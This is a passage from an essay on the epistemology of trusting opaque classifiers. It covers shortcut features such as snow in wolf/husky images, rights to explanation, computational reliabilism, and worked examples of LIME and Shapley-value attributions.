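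Someone who doesn't know which features a classifier uses may still have a reason to doubt it, based on what they know about similar classifiers. For example, many classifiers of newsgroup messages turned out to use the headers, so a person who knows this has a specific reason to doubt another classifier of this kind. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that when an error could have serious moral or legal consequences, responsible people cannot just assume a system's results are correct and have to assess whether the system is trustworthy. Finding out which features it uses is only one way to do this.

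Testing can remove such a doubt, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the staff think that one in five programs of this kind uses only snow and would be right about 10% of the shelter's animals, while the other four would be right about 90%. Before any test, they should expect an accuracy of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 90%, or 74%. They then try the program on five randomly chosen animals, and it gets all five right. This result is 9⁵, or 59,049, times as probable for a good program as for a snow program, so the odds that theirs is a good one rise from 4 to 1 to about 236,000 to 1. Real programs don't fall into just two kinds, and a program could have some other flaw that five animals don't reveal. Still, the staff have resolved their original doubt without learning any of the features the program uses.

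### What makes a feature the right one

All of these arguments assume that we can tell a right feature from a wrong one. Wolves live where it snows, so snow is causally linked to the species through habitat, and we can't call it a wrong feature for lacking a causal connection. Vandenburgh describes shortcuts roughly as features that lack one, though he admits in a note that animals and their backgrounds are not independent. Requiring a feature to cause the class would also exclude too much. A doctor can rightly use a rash to diagnose measles, even though the rash doesn't cause the disease.

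Stability is a more promising test. A feature is stable if it goes with the class everywhere the classifier will be used. Head shape is stable across both the valley and the shelter, but snow is stable only within the valley. Smart and colleagues mention a natural example of an unstable feature. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light, but oil polarises light much more strongly, so they land in pools of oil and get stuck. The cue is excellent where there is no oil. By this standard, whether a feature is right depends on where the classifier will be used.

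It would also be odd to forbid a classifier to use snow at all. A ranger who sees a grey shape on a distant snowfield rightly takes the snow into account. Suppose wolves and huskies are equally common, and 80% of wolves but only 20% of huskies stand in snow. An animal in snow is then four times as likely to be a wolf as a husky. If the ranger gets close enough to see a face that is twenty times as common among huskies as among wolves, the odds become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, in favour of a husky (assuming that face and background are independent within each species). The snow program would still answer "wolf", because its mistake was to use no other evidence besides the snow.

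Features that people cannot name pose a further difficulty. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An altered photograph of a horse still looks like a horse to a person, but the network classifies it as a dog. In one experiment, they altered many photographs this way, labelled each with the class the network now assigned it, and trained a new network on the results. Nearly every label looked wrong to people, yet the new network did much better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that standard datasets contain many features that predict the class very well but are brittle and incomprehensible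 to people.

In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner asks what it would mean for science if classifiers use useful patterns that nobody can interpret. Such a pattern might be an artefact, which comes from the instruments or the procedure instead of the thing under study, or it might be a real property of the world that people cannot perceive, and high accuracy on similar data doesn't show which.

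If a classifier relies on such patterns, its users may never be able to list its features in words they understand. Requiring such a list would rule out the classifier even if the patterns were stable. The patterns are brittle, so someone can exploit them. But Vandenburgh holds that this undermines knowledge only where attacks are reasonably likely, just as the possibility of mules disguised as zebras doesn't stop visitors to an ordinary zoo from knowing that they are looking at zebras. His argument is therefore compatible with knowledge based on features that no one can describe.

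### Judging people

In decisions about people, a feature can be wrong because it is not a fair ground for judging the person. Someone refused a loan because of her postcode may well have a complaint, even if postcodes predict repayment accurately and will go on doing so. This objection does not apply when a program identifies a husky because of the grass.

Smart and colleagues separate this moral demand from the demand for knowledge. They accept that a reliable process can justify believing a model's output even when nobody can explain it, and so think many calls for explanation are misplaced. They are concerned with what institutions do with the output. For example, courts have used risk scores to help decide whether to release prisoners. A score may correctly describe how often the police will re-arrest members of a group of 10,000 prisoners, but it doesn't explain why a particular prisoner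 is likely to be re-arrested, and he cannot change the score by giving the model new information. Smart and colleagues argue that such a decision is morally justified only if the people affected can contest it and somebody is answerable for it. They want institutions to build human procedures around the model that make both possible.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases a similar demand on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to represent their interests to those in power, plan around the rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in institutions people cannot realistically avoid. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected each time after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a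 discrimination complaint.

Vredenburgh argues that knowing the feature is often not enough. An applicant who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably won't know that the employer was using the score to estimate trustworthiness, or that it may be a poor way to do so. She needs to know the rule and the reasons for it, but not the details of the computation. Vredenburgh asks only for a high-level description of the rules, which even an institution with a very complex model might be able to provide. For example, Vredenburgh describes an Australian system for detecting welfare fraud that assumed people earned their yearly income evenly through the year. That one-sentence description is enough for a seasonal worker to see why the system wrongly calculated that she owes money.

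Justifying the use of a model and helping someone contest its decision are different tasks. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes them by who needs the information and what it concerns. Experts can justify the use of a model by testing and monitoring it as a whole, whereas a person contesting a past decision has to find the error in that particular decision. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

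Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that is right about 95% of patients and predicts chronic fatigue for a man called Yaojun because he is vegan. Diet is a reasonable feature to use, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a shortage of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with that condition tend to have too much iron. The hospital may be justified in using the model, but Yaojun still has good grounds to think he is one of the 5% it gets wrong. To make that case, he has to know that the prediction depended on his diet, which he can't learn from the model's track record.

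Such information is hard to provide. It often takes the form of a counterfactual explanation, which states how the answer would change if part of the input were different, and many such explanations can be true of a single decision. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires checking the suspect features both singly and in combination, and ten features give 1,023 sets to check. Some errors are easier to find without an explanation. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts incorrectly, the simplest remedy is to show her the record. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker, but concede that this would cost money and could put private data at risk.

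Critics doubt that institutions owe people this much. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. Others complain that advocates hold algorithms to a higher standard than ordinary offices, which often give poor reasons or none. The moral argument is strong where a decision seriously affects someone who cannot avoid it and may need to challenge it, but it does not show that a shelter needs an explanation before trusting a program that assesses dogs.

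### Predicting and understanding

Scientists often want more from a model than correct answers. A biologist may hope to learn from a classifier how wolves and huskies differ, and a doctor may hope to learn how a disease develops. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that a model's opacity is usually not the main obstacle to learning such things.

Sullivan's leading example is a model whose rule anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard to represent two groups of residents. He moved a coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. After enough moves the board was segregated, although a coin would have stayed in place with only 30% of its neighbours of its own type. The model alone could show only how segregation might arise. To explain segregation in real cities with it, researchers needed evidence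 that people's preferences drive where they move, and they found limited evidence of this only years later. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence link uncertainty, because it concerns the link between the model and the world.

On her view, an opaque network with good evidence for this link could provide more understanding than a transparent model without such evidence. Her later paper *Do ML models represent their targets?* adds that a model can be useful to science without resembling what it models, as highly simplified "toy" models often are. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* argues that scientists need stronger outside evidence for a model when its errors would do more harm.

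Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation would not show scientists that the model works the way the process in the world does. Scientists check reliability by comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the process works. Matching outputs can't establish that the two work the same way, because different procedures can produce exactly the same results.

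In the valley, the snow program could classify every animal correctly, and LIME could correctly identify snow as the feature it uses, but a biologist would learn nothing from either about what distinguishes wolves from huskies. Oh and Jin say that scientists need something more to get from the explanation to a claim about nature, such as an established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Scientists can use the explanation to decide what to test, but even that takes some background knowledge, because otherwise they can't tell a promising feature from an accident of the data.

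Oh and Jin explicitly leave prediction out of their conclusion. They agree that people can be justified in believing a reliable model's output without any account of why it is right. Their argument shows that someone who wants to understand the world needs more than a list of the features a model uses, but it doesn't support a general rule that trusting a model requires knowing which features it uses.

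Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks that Sullivan expects too much of these models and misidentifies what is missing. In Jensen's view, a well-tested model already has a link to the world because it has found real connections in real data, but scientists don't know the causal mechanism behind those connections. For instance, if a network predicts diabetes from hospital records, its success is evidence that something connects the records with the disease, but researchers still have to find out what.

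## Arguments that a proven track record is enough

Oh and Jin concede that a reliable model can justify belief in its outputs, and some philosophers think reliability is enough. They start from process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant circumstances. Looking at things in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, so people could justifiably believe their eyes long before anyone understood the retina.

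In 2018 Durán and Formanek applied this theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended it to medicine. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that medical staff can justifiably trust its doses because the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow the calculation. Their formal definition, taken from Durán and Formanek, is roughly that a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. Few people would dispute this, but it is hard to tell the two systems apart when both have produced good results.

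Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, calls the theory externalist because it places justification outside the algorithm's inner workings. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Taken literally, this means that if workers at the northern shelter had bought a carefully built program from a stranger and never checked an answer, they would be justified in believing its outputs as long as it was reliable, even though they had no reason to think it was. The definition doesn't help anyone decide which program to buy, but most of the theory is about evidence that would help them decide.

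### Signs of reliability

Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of reliability from Durán and Formanek:

- Verification and validation. People verify a program by comparing its answers with known solutions, and validate it by comparing them with data from the world. To validate a program that predicts how a disease will progress, they can use the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease.
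- Robustness analysis, which shows whether a result reflects the core of a model or an accident of how someone built it. If a small change to one simplifying assumption doubled the dose that dose-AI recommends, the dose would deserve less trust.
- A history of successes and failures. Best-first search, which explores a network by following the most promising link first, has a good record, and this counts in favour of a drug-finding system that uses it. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients overdoses because its makers had tested its software too little, and competent programmers now try to avoid such mistakes.
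- Expert knowledge. Physicians and chemists can advise on a medical program and check its results even if they have little idea how programmers build one.

Durán's 2025 version sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, fit with existing scientific knowledge, and acceptance after scrutiny by other scientists and the public. His main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and suggested treating Covid-19 with baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system worked from a map of known links between genes, diseases and drugs, so it fitted well with existing knowledge. Other doctors then warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, making it dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. The team behind the suggestion largely agreed. In Durán's view, such debates help establish how far a system is reliable, and this one identified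 a group of patients for whom the suggested treatment was not safe.

Durán uses "reliability" to mean a program's tendency to be right, including in cases that haven't come up yet, and denies that it is merely a matter of track record. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) nevertheless interprets his theory as being about how frequently a program is right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, say the theory is compatible with either reading. The choice matters for the snow program, which has a nearly perfect record in the valley but would get huskies wrong if any arrived.

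### A classifier of faces

Durán also describes a classifier that he thinks nobody should believe despite its high score. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. Its area under the curve was 0.954, which means it had about a 95% chance of ranking a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán misreads this as the network being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy was 48%, about what guessing would give. This suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

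Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and that the network has no connection with what researchers know about either. He concludes that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing that someone is a criminal from the face alone, however accurate their network is. This is an odd conclusion for a reliabilist, because if the network stayed accurate on new faces in new cities, believing its answers would be a reliable way to form beliefs, even if acting on them were an outrage. It would be enough to object that Wu and Zhang's evidence came from one collection of photographs. Durán himself wonders in a note whether the score would hold up on larger and more varied data.

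Durán's objection also depends on knowing something about the features. He judges that faces are the wrong kind of evidence, which he can do only because he knows that the network's only inputs are faces. Ferrario and colleagues are more explicit and include among their indicators whether the inputs and features a system uses are relevant and adequate for its task. They give no indicator a fixed weight, so people can still have other grounds for trusting a classifier whose features are unknown. This brings computational reliabilism close to the conditional reading, on which people need to know the features when the other evidence doesn't cover the intended use.

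### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma have a separate argument against relying on explanations. Suppose a black box, A, classifies moles, and a second program, P, explains A's answers by pointing to the size, shape and colour of each mole. A doctor who believes P needs a reason to think P describes A correctly. But P is also a program, and it may be just as opaque as A. It could ignore a variable that matters. Using a third program to explain P would raise the same problem. Durán and Jongsma call this the "algorithm regress" in their reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021).

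They are right that a convincing picture of how A works is no evidence that the picture is faithful. But the doctor may not have to understand P. Reliabilists think that people can trust A without knowing how it works if there is enough evidence that its answers are right, so they should apply the same standard to P. If P had found the right feature in a hundred classifiers whose features the experimenters already knew, a reliabilist should count this as a reason to trust P's result for the next classifier, provided it resembles the others.

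Experiments can also stop the regress. If LIME indicates that a classifier relies on snow, someone can test this by pasting a husky onto different backgrounds and checking whether the classification changes. They can accept the result without trusting LIME. The same is true of any explanation that makes a prediction people can test on the original program.

Such tests have limits. Pasting a husky into a picture may affect the classifier's answer for reasons unrelated to snow, and a hundred pairs of pictures can't show that the answer never depends on anything else. Some explanations also make no prediction that is easy to test. If P reports that a mole's colour contributed 0.31 to the answer and its shape 0.27, a doctor would have trouble thinking of an altered mole that would prove these numbers wrong. The regress argument is stronger in such cases, because the doctor has to trust P's explanation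 without an easy way to test it.

The regress doesn't arise for a model simple enough for people to read directly. Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on such models might defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on how much accuracy people would lose by using them, which varies from task to task.

Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency was unclear at first. Their 2021 article calls it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable, which seems to contradict the rest of their argument. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in a commentary, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. In their response, Durán and Jongsma insist that computational reliabilism doesn't require anyone to look inside the algorithm.

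### Medicines and human experts

Doctors used aspirin for many years before anyone understood how it worked. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used such treatments to defend opaque models. He described medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque", and argued that being able to explain a result can matter less than being able to produce it and check its accuracy. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) argues that a drug's mechanism can in practice be as opaque as a machine-learning model, because the drug may act through millions of interacting parts. Medicine's process for evaluating new treatments could therefore guide the evaluation of classifiers.

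Véliz and colleagues point out two differences between aspirin and algorithms. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. People also decide how an algorithm works and could perhaps build one that is easier to understand, while the way aspirin works is a natural fact. A hospital can deal with the first difference by freezing its program, but its patients and equipment will still change. Two hospitals' scanners may produce quite different images of the same lung, and a classifier may be much more sensitive to this than a patient's body is to where he takes aspirin. The comparison with aspirin therefore gives much stronger reason to trust a classifier that someone has tested as carefully as a drug, for a named use and a named group of patients, than one that has only a high held-out accuracy.

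In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions the demand for interpretable models. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people want it as a means to further goals, which they can often reach without it. For example, a bank worried about discrimination can compare how often its program refuses men and women who would have repaid their loans. Babic and Cohen (2024) add that current explanation methods often can't reveal the actual reasons behind a decision or support moral and legal judgments about it.

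The best reply to Krishnan is that the bank's comparison may not be practical. The bank has to think of checking sex, have a record of each applicant's sex, and have some way to tell who would have repaid. If it can do none of this, finding out which features the program uses, though only a means, may be the best one left.

Human experts are opaque too. A radiologist may be unable to say exactly what in a scan made her suspect a tumour, but hospitals rely on her anyway. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen holds that science requires trust between people who can take responsibility for their work, and that nobody can take responsibility for how an opaque AI system processes information. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, disagrees, partly because some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in science done entirely by humans. In a later reply, Peters argues that Koskinen overlooks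 similarities between human and AI opacity.

Someone who sides with Koskinen can answer that other radiologists know roughly what mistakes she is likely to make, because they have similar eyes and training. They can be fairly confident that she doesn't diagnose tumours from the typeface on the label, but no one can rule this out for a network without checking. So if she and a program have both been right about 950 of 1,000 scans, her record gives more reason for confidence about an unfamiliar kind of scan. People can also question her about a doubtful case and hold her to account for her answer. Her advantage in predictability could shrink as people learn more about how networks typically fail.

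### Kinds of trust

Part of the disagreement is about what trust is. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability may be necessary for some kinds of trust, but that these kinds are not appropriate for AI. He describes several kinds in a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). The weakest is reliance, such as relying on a ladder when climbing it. A slightly stronger kind adds an unquestioning attitude, so the person stops asking whether to rely on the thing. In another kind, people hand over the authority to decide, as they do when they give a lawyer power of attorney.

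Trust between people can require more than a track record. Someone who asks a friend to look after her cat may expect him to feel an obligation to her, and she has to understand his motives to know whether he does. Baron agrees that this kind of trust requires an explanation of why the other party acts as it does. He thinks it would be a mistake to trust present AI systems in this way, because they have no goodwill or moral commitments. People can still trust the systems' designers this way, as they can the designers of any other technology.

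Baron thinks evidence that a system works is enough for the weaker kinds of trust. He imagines someone who finds an alien device in a field and discovers that it is very good at recommending recipes she likes. After using it for a while, she can reasonably rely on it, even if explaining how it works is impossible in principle. He allows that an explanation would make it easier to rely on the device.

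Nickel (2022), in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, describes trust as handing over authority. In his account, developers who invite doctors to give a program authority over medical questions take on commitments to those doctors. If the program fails, the doctors can complain to the developers, although they couldn't sensibly feel betrayed by the program.

According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron holds that people can appropriately trust unexplainable systems if they have a "sound inductive basis", while Fan, who replied to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), holds that the systems' opacity disqualifies them as objects of trust. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

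How far a good record justifies trust depends on which cases it covers. Suppose the owner of the alien device develops a nut allergy. A hundred good dinners have shown that the device suits her tastes, but not whether it would take account of her health. It seems she had good grounds to trust it for ordinary dinners but has none yet for nut-free ones, so she should be careful now. A critic of Baron could say that she was wrong to trust such a device in the first place, but that seems less accurate.

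In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and colleagues (2021) define trust as trust in a program to keep a particular contract, such as "identify strays correctly in this yard in winter". The program is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust in it is warranted if it results from that trustworthiness. If a worker would trust the program just as much after someone secretly replaced it with a bad one, her trust is not warranted. Trust can be warranted because the program's reasoning makes sense to the person or because of outside evidence such as test results, so knowing the features is not the only way to reach warranted trust.

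*Justifiability and AI* proposes asking whether an algorithm is justifiable instead of whether it is explainable. It distinguishes motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. If a landlord turns away a tenant out of spite, and the tenant also has a long history of unpaid rent, spite is the motivating reason and the unpaid rent is a normative one. Similarly, there can be good reasons to accept a program's output even if nobody can find out what produced it.

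The landlord's decision happened to be defensible, but a spiteful landlord will also turn away good tenants. Likewise, a good reason for one of a program's outputs supports trusting the next only if there are usually good reasons for its outputs. To establish that, people again need either a relevant track record or some knowledge of how the program works.

### Reliable over which cases?

According to Goldman's theory, a reliable process is usually right in the relevant circumstances, but it is often unclear which ones those are. Philosophers call this the generality problem. People can describe the process that produced an answer more or less broadly, and its success rate can depend on the description.

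Suppose people have used the snow program on 1,000 wolves in the valley, all in snow, and on 50 wolves and 50 huskies at the northern shelter, where 5 of the wolves and 45 of the huskies stood in snow. The program was right about every animal in the valley, but at the shelter it was right only about the 5 wolves in snow and the 5 huskies off snow. Every description in the table fits the program's answer about one of those 5 wolves.

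| Description of the process | Right answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the program | 1,010 of 1,100 | 92% |
| Using the program on an animal in snow | 1,005 of 1,050 | 96% |
| Using the program at the shelter | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Using the program on a wolf in snow | 1,005 of 1,005 | 100% |

A worker who believes this answer has used a very reliable process under three of the descriptions, but a very unreliable one under the description that mentions the shelter. A reliabilist has to say which description to judge the process by.

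The last row can be excluded because nobody can apply it without already knowing that the animal is a wolf. Of the others, the shelter staff should prefer the one about the shelter, since their next animal will arrive there, and they can make this choice without knowing anything about snow.

Differences other than place could also matter. Perhaps the shelter has a new camera, the huskies moult in spring, and a different worker takes the photographs on Sundays. If the staff count only earlier cases that match the next animal in every known respect, they will have none left, so they have to ignore some differences. Someone who knows that the program relies on snow can see that the weather matters and the worker doesn't, unless he takes the photographs indoors. Without this knowledge, the staff have to rely on general experience with image classifiers, such as knowing that a new camera can cause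 errors.

Random sampling reduces the need to choose which conditions to test. If the staff check 200 animals picked at random over a whole year, the sample will include Sundays, moulting huskies and snowy days in roughly the right proportions, whether or not anyone has thought of them. This gives a fair estimate of the program's accuracy at the shelter in a year like that one. The staff can't use that estimate to predict what will happen in a very different year, or to judge how far to trust the answer about one particular husky on a snowy morning. For that, they need some idea of what could change the program's answers, and knowing which features it uses is the most direct way to get one.

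Durán accepts that a program may be reliable only locally. His example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as a success in the United States, though he also mentions reports that many claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to local doctors' judgment. The system was not necessarily wrong when it disagreed with them, but the disagreement means that its American record can't be assumed to hold there. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) interprets Sullivan's link uncertainty as a similar difficulty in establishing an opaque model's external validity, meaning whether its results hold beyond the setting in which researchers obtained them.

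A program can also become unreliable in the same place where it used to work well. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that rates how serious a patient's cancer is. When scans are unclear for patients who live near a toxic factory, the program uses their postcode and correctly diagnoses a serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the program still makes the same diagnosis, so surgeons remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. This overtreatment is hard to spot because no one sees what would have happened without surgery.

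Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised controlled trials can reveal such overtreatment, not the indicators in computational reliabilism. If the hospital had known that the program used the postcode, it would at least have had a warning when the factory closed.

Ferrario and colleagues treat a program and the person using it as a single process with its own reliability. If a shelter worker looks at each animal and overrules the snow program when its answer is plainly wrong, the two together may be right far more often than the program alone. Ferrario and colleagues count it as evidence of reliability if the pair makes fewer errors than either would alone, but they don't require this, because nobody can improve on a perfect program.

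### From belief to action

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable program settles what a doctor should do. In one of their examples, a program detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They can agree that the program is right about the risk and still disagree about the treatment.

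Véliz and colleagues accept that being justified in believing something is different from being justified in acting on it. A doctor may justifiably believe that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. But they object that medical programs often mix the two questions. A program that diagnoses illness may contain a judgment about what a normal body is, and one that recommends chemotherapy may assume how much pain a longer life is worth. If the program is opaque, the patient and her doctor have trouble finding and challenging such assumptions. A good track record can't resolve this, because people must decide how much the pain matters before they can count the recommendations that were right.

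Durán and Jongsma blame this kind of problem on a lack of choice, not on opacity. They suggest that a program rank several suitable treatments and that doctors discuss the options with the patient. This would help, but a ranking also depends on a view of what is better. A patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering could be misled by a list that puts the treatment with the longest survival first. To use the list sensibly, she has to know what criterion it ranks treatments by. The developers can tell her that even if they can't explain how the network makes its predictions.

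Véliz and colleagues also worry about automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate the reliability of automated systems. A doctor may have good reason to trust a program and still trust it too much. Véliz and colleagues wonder whether being able to retrace how the program reached a recommendation would offer some protection, which would need to be tested in experiments.

Huang and Grote add that when public institutions use a classifier, ordinary people usually lack the statistical and technical expertise to judge its reliability, so developers and the institutions have to show that it is reliable. Even then, citizens may reasonably object if officials can't justify the decisions by principles that the public shares.

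## How explanation methods identify the features a classifier used

People who think a track record can justify trust may still want to know which features a classifier uses. With an opaque model, they have to infer the features, usually by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues tried on the wolf and husky photographs, does this in a way that is easy to follow by hand.

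### LIME step by step

To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "wolf", a program running LIME does the following:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar colour.
2. It makes many copies and greys out a random set of patches in each.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
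5. It fits a simple formula that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches were visible.

LIME's formula is a constant plus one number for each visible patch, and these numbers are the explanation. For text, it uses words instead of patches. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier, and it explains each class separately. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a walk-through by the method's inventors, uses a photograph that a network labeled "tree frog", with "pool table" as its second choice. The explanation for "tree frog" was mainly the frog's face. The inventors trace "pool table" to the frog's hands and eyes, which look a little like billiard balls.

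To state this exactly, let x be the photograph, z an altered copy, and z′ the list of ones and zeros that records which patches of z are visible. Let f(z) be the classifier's probability of "wolf" for z, and g(z′) the simple formula's estimate of that probability. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g fits the classifier near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω(g) zero if g uses at most K patches and infinite if it uses more, so the user never sees more than K patches. (Statisticians call such a formula a sparse linear model.) L is a weighted squared loss:

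L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the altered copies. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose a photograph has only three patches, which show snow, an animal and trees. The classifier's output is 0.1 + 0.75 × snow + 0.05 × animal, where each word stands for 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. The user doesn't know this and sees only the outputs. The weights in the table follow the default settings of the LIME software, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe them in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*

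| Snow | Animal | Trees | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.0003 |

The four outputs with snow visible average 0.875 and the four without it average 0.125, so the number for snow is the difference, 0.75. The same subtraction gives 0.525 − 0.475 = 0.05 for the animal and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the trees. Because this classifier is linear, the right formula fits all eight rows perfectly, whatever the weights. Real networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui prove that when LIME weights all copies about equally and uses enough of them, its number for a patch is still a difference between two averages of this kind.

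Users can test the weights an explanation assigns to words by deleting those words and checking how the prediction changes. In his blog post *LIME*, Ribeiro explains a classifier's prediction that a newsgroup message had a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP" had weights of 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should have lowered the probability to about 0.31, and it did.

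### Choosing the patches and the filling

The result also depends on how the software divides the picture. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of dividing biological images and found that the parts LIME picked out varied strongly. LIME's default method agreed least with the areas people had marked as relevant. Low agreement alone doesn't make the default the worst method, since a classifier may rely on areas that no person would mark.

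The colour used to fill a hidden patch also affects the result. By default, the software uses the patch's own average colour rather than grey. The average colour of an evenly white patch of snow is white, so "hiding" it would barely change the picture. Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis suggests that such a patch could get a number near zero even if the classifier depends on it. A user who suspects that the classifier relies on snow can choose another colour, but a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) proposes using a second network to fill the gaps with plausible content instead.

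### When either of two features is enough

A simpler method is to hide each patch on its own and record how far the output falls. This works for the three-patch photograph. But suppose another classifier outputs 1 ("wolf") if either snow or a pale sky is visible, and 0 otherwise. If the photograph has both, hiding either one leaves the output at 1 because the other is still visible. Both patches therefore score zero, although they are the only patches the classifier uses. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem with decision trees, where changing one feature at a time often had no effect.

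In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) recommend Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A patch's Shapley value is the change in output when that patch is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the patches one at a time. Whichever of the snow and sky patches appears first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

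The general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the output when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For snow, S can be empty or contain only the sky. The empty set contributes ½ × (1 − 0) and the sky contributes ½ × (1 − 1), which add up to 0.5.

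Lundberg and Lee show that among explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The numbers, together with a constant for the empty input, add up to the model's actual output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number doesn't fall.

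LIME can violate the first. If the four versions of the snow-or-sky photograph are weighted equally, the best-fitting linear formula is 0.25 + 0.5 × snow + 0.5 × sky, which gives the full photograph 1.25 instead of the model's 1. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, includes a version of LIME whose weights force the formula to match the model exactly on the full and the empty photograph.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. Fifty patches have about 10¹⁵ subsets, so software has to estimate the values, for example by sampling. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares ways of doing this. Shapley values also require a definition of a missing feature. SHAP averages the model's output over the values the missing feature might have had. To make this practical, the usual approximations treat the features as independent, but snow and pale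 skies probably are not.

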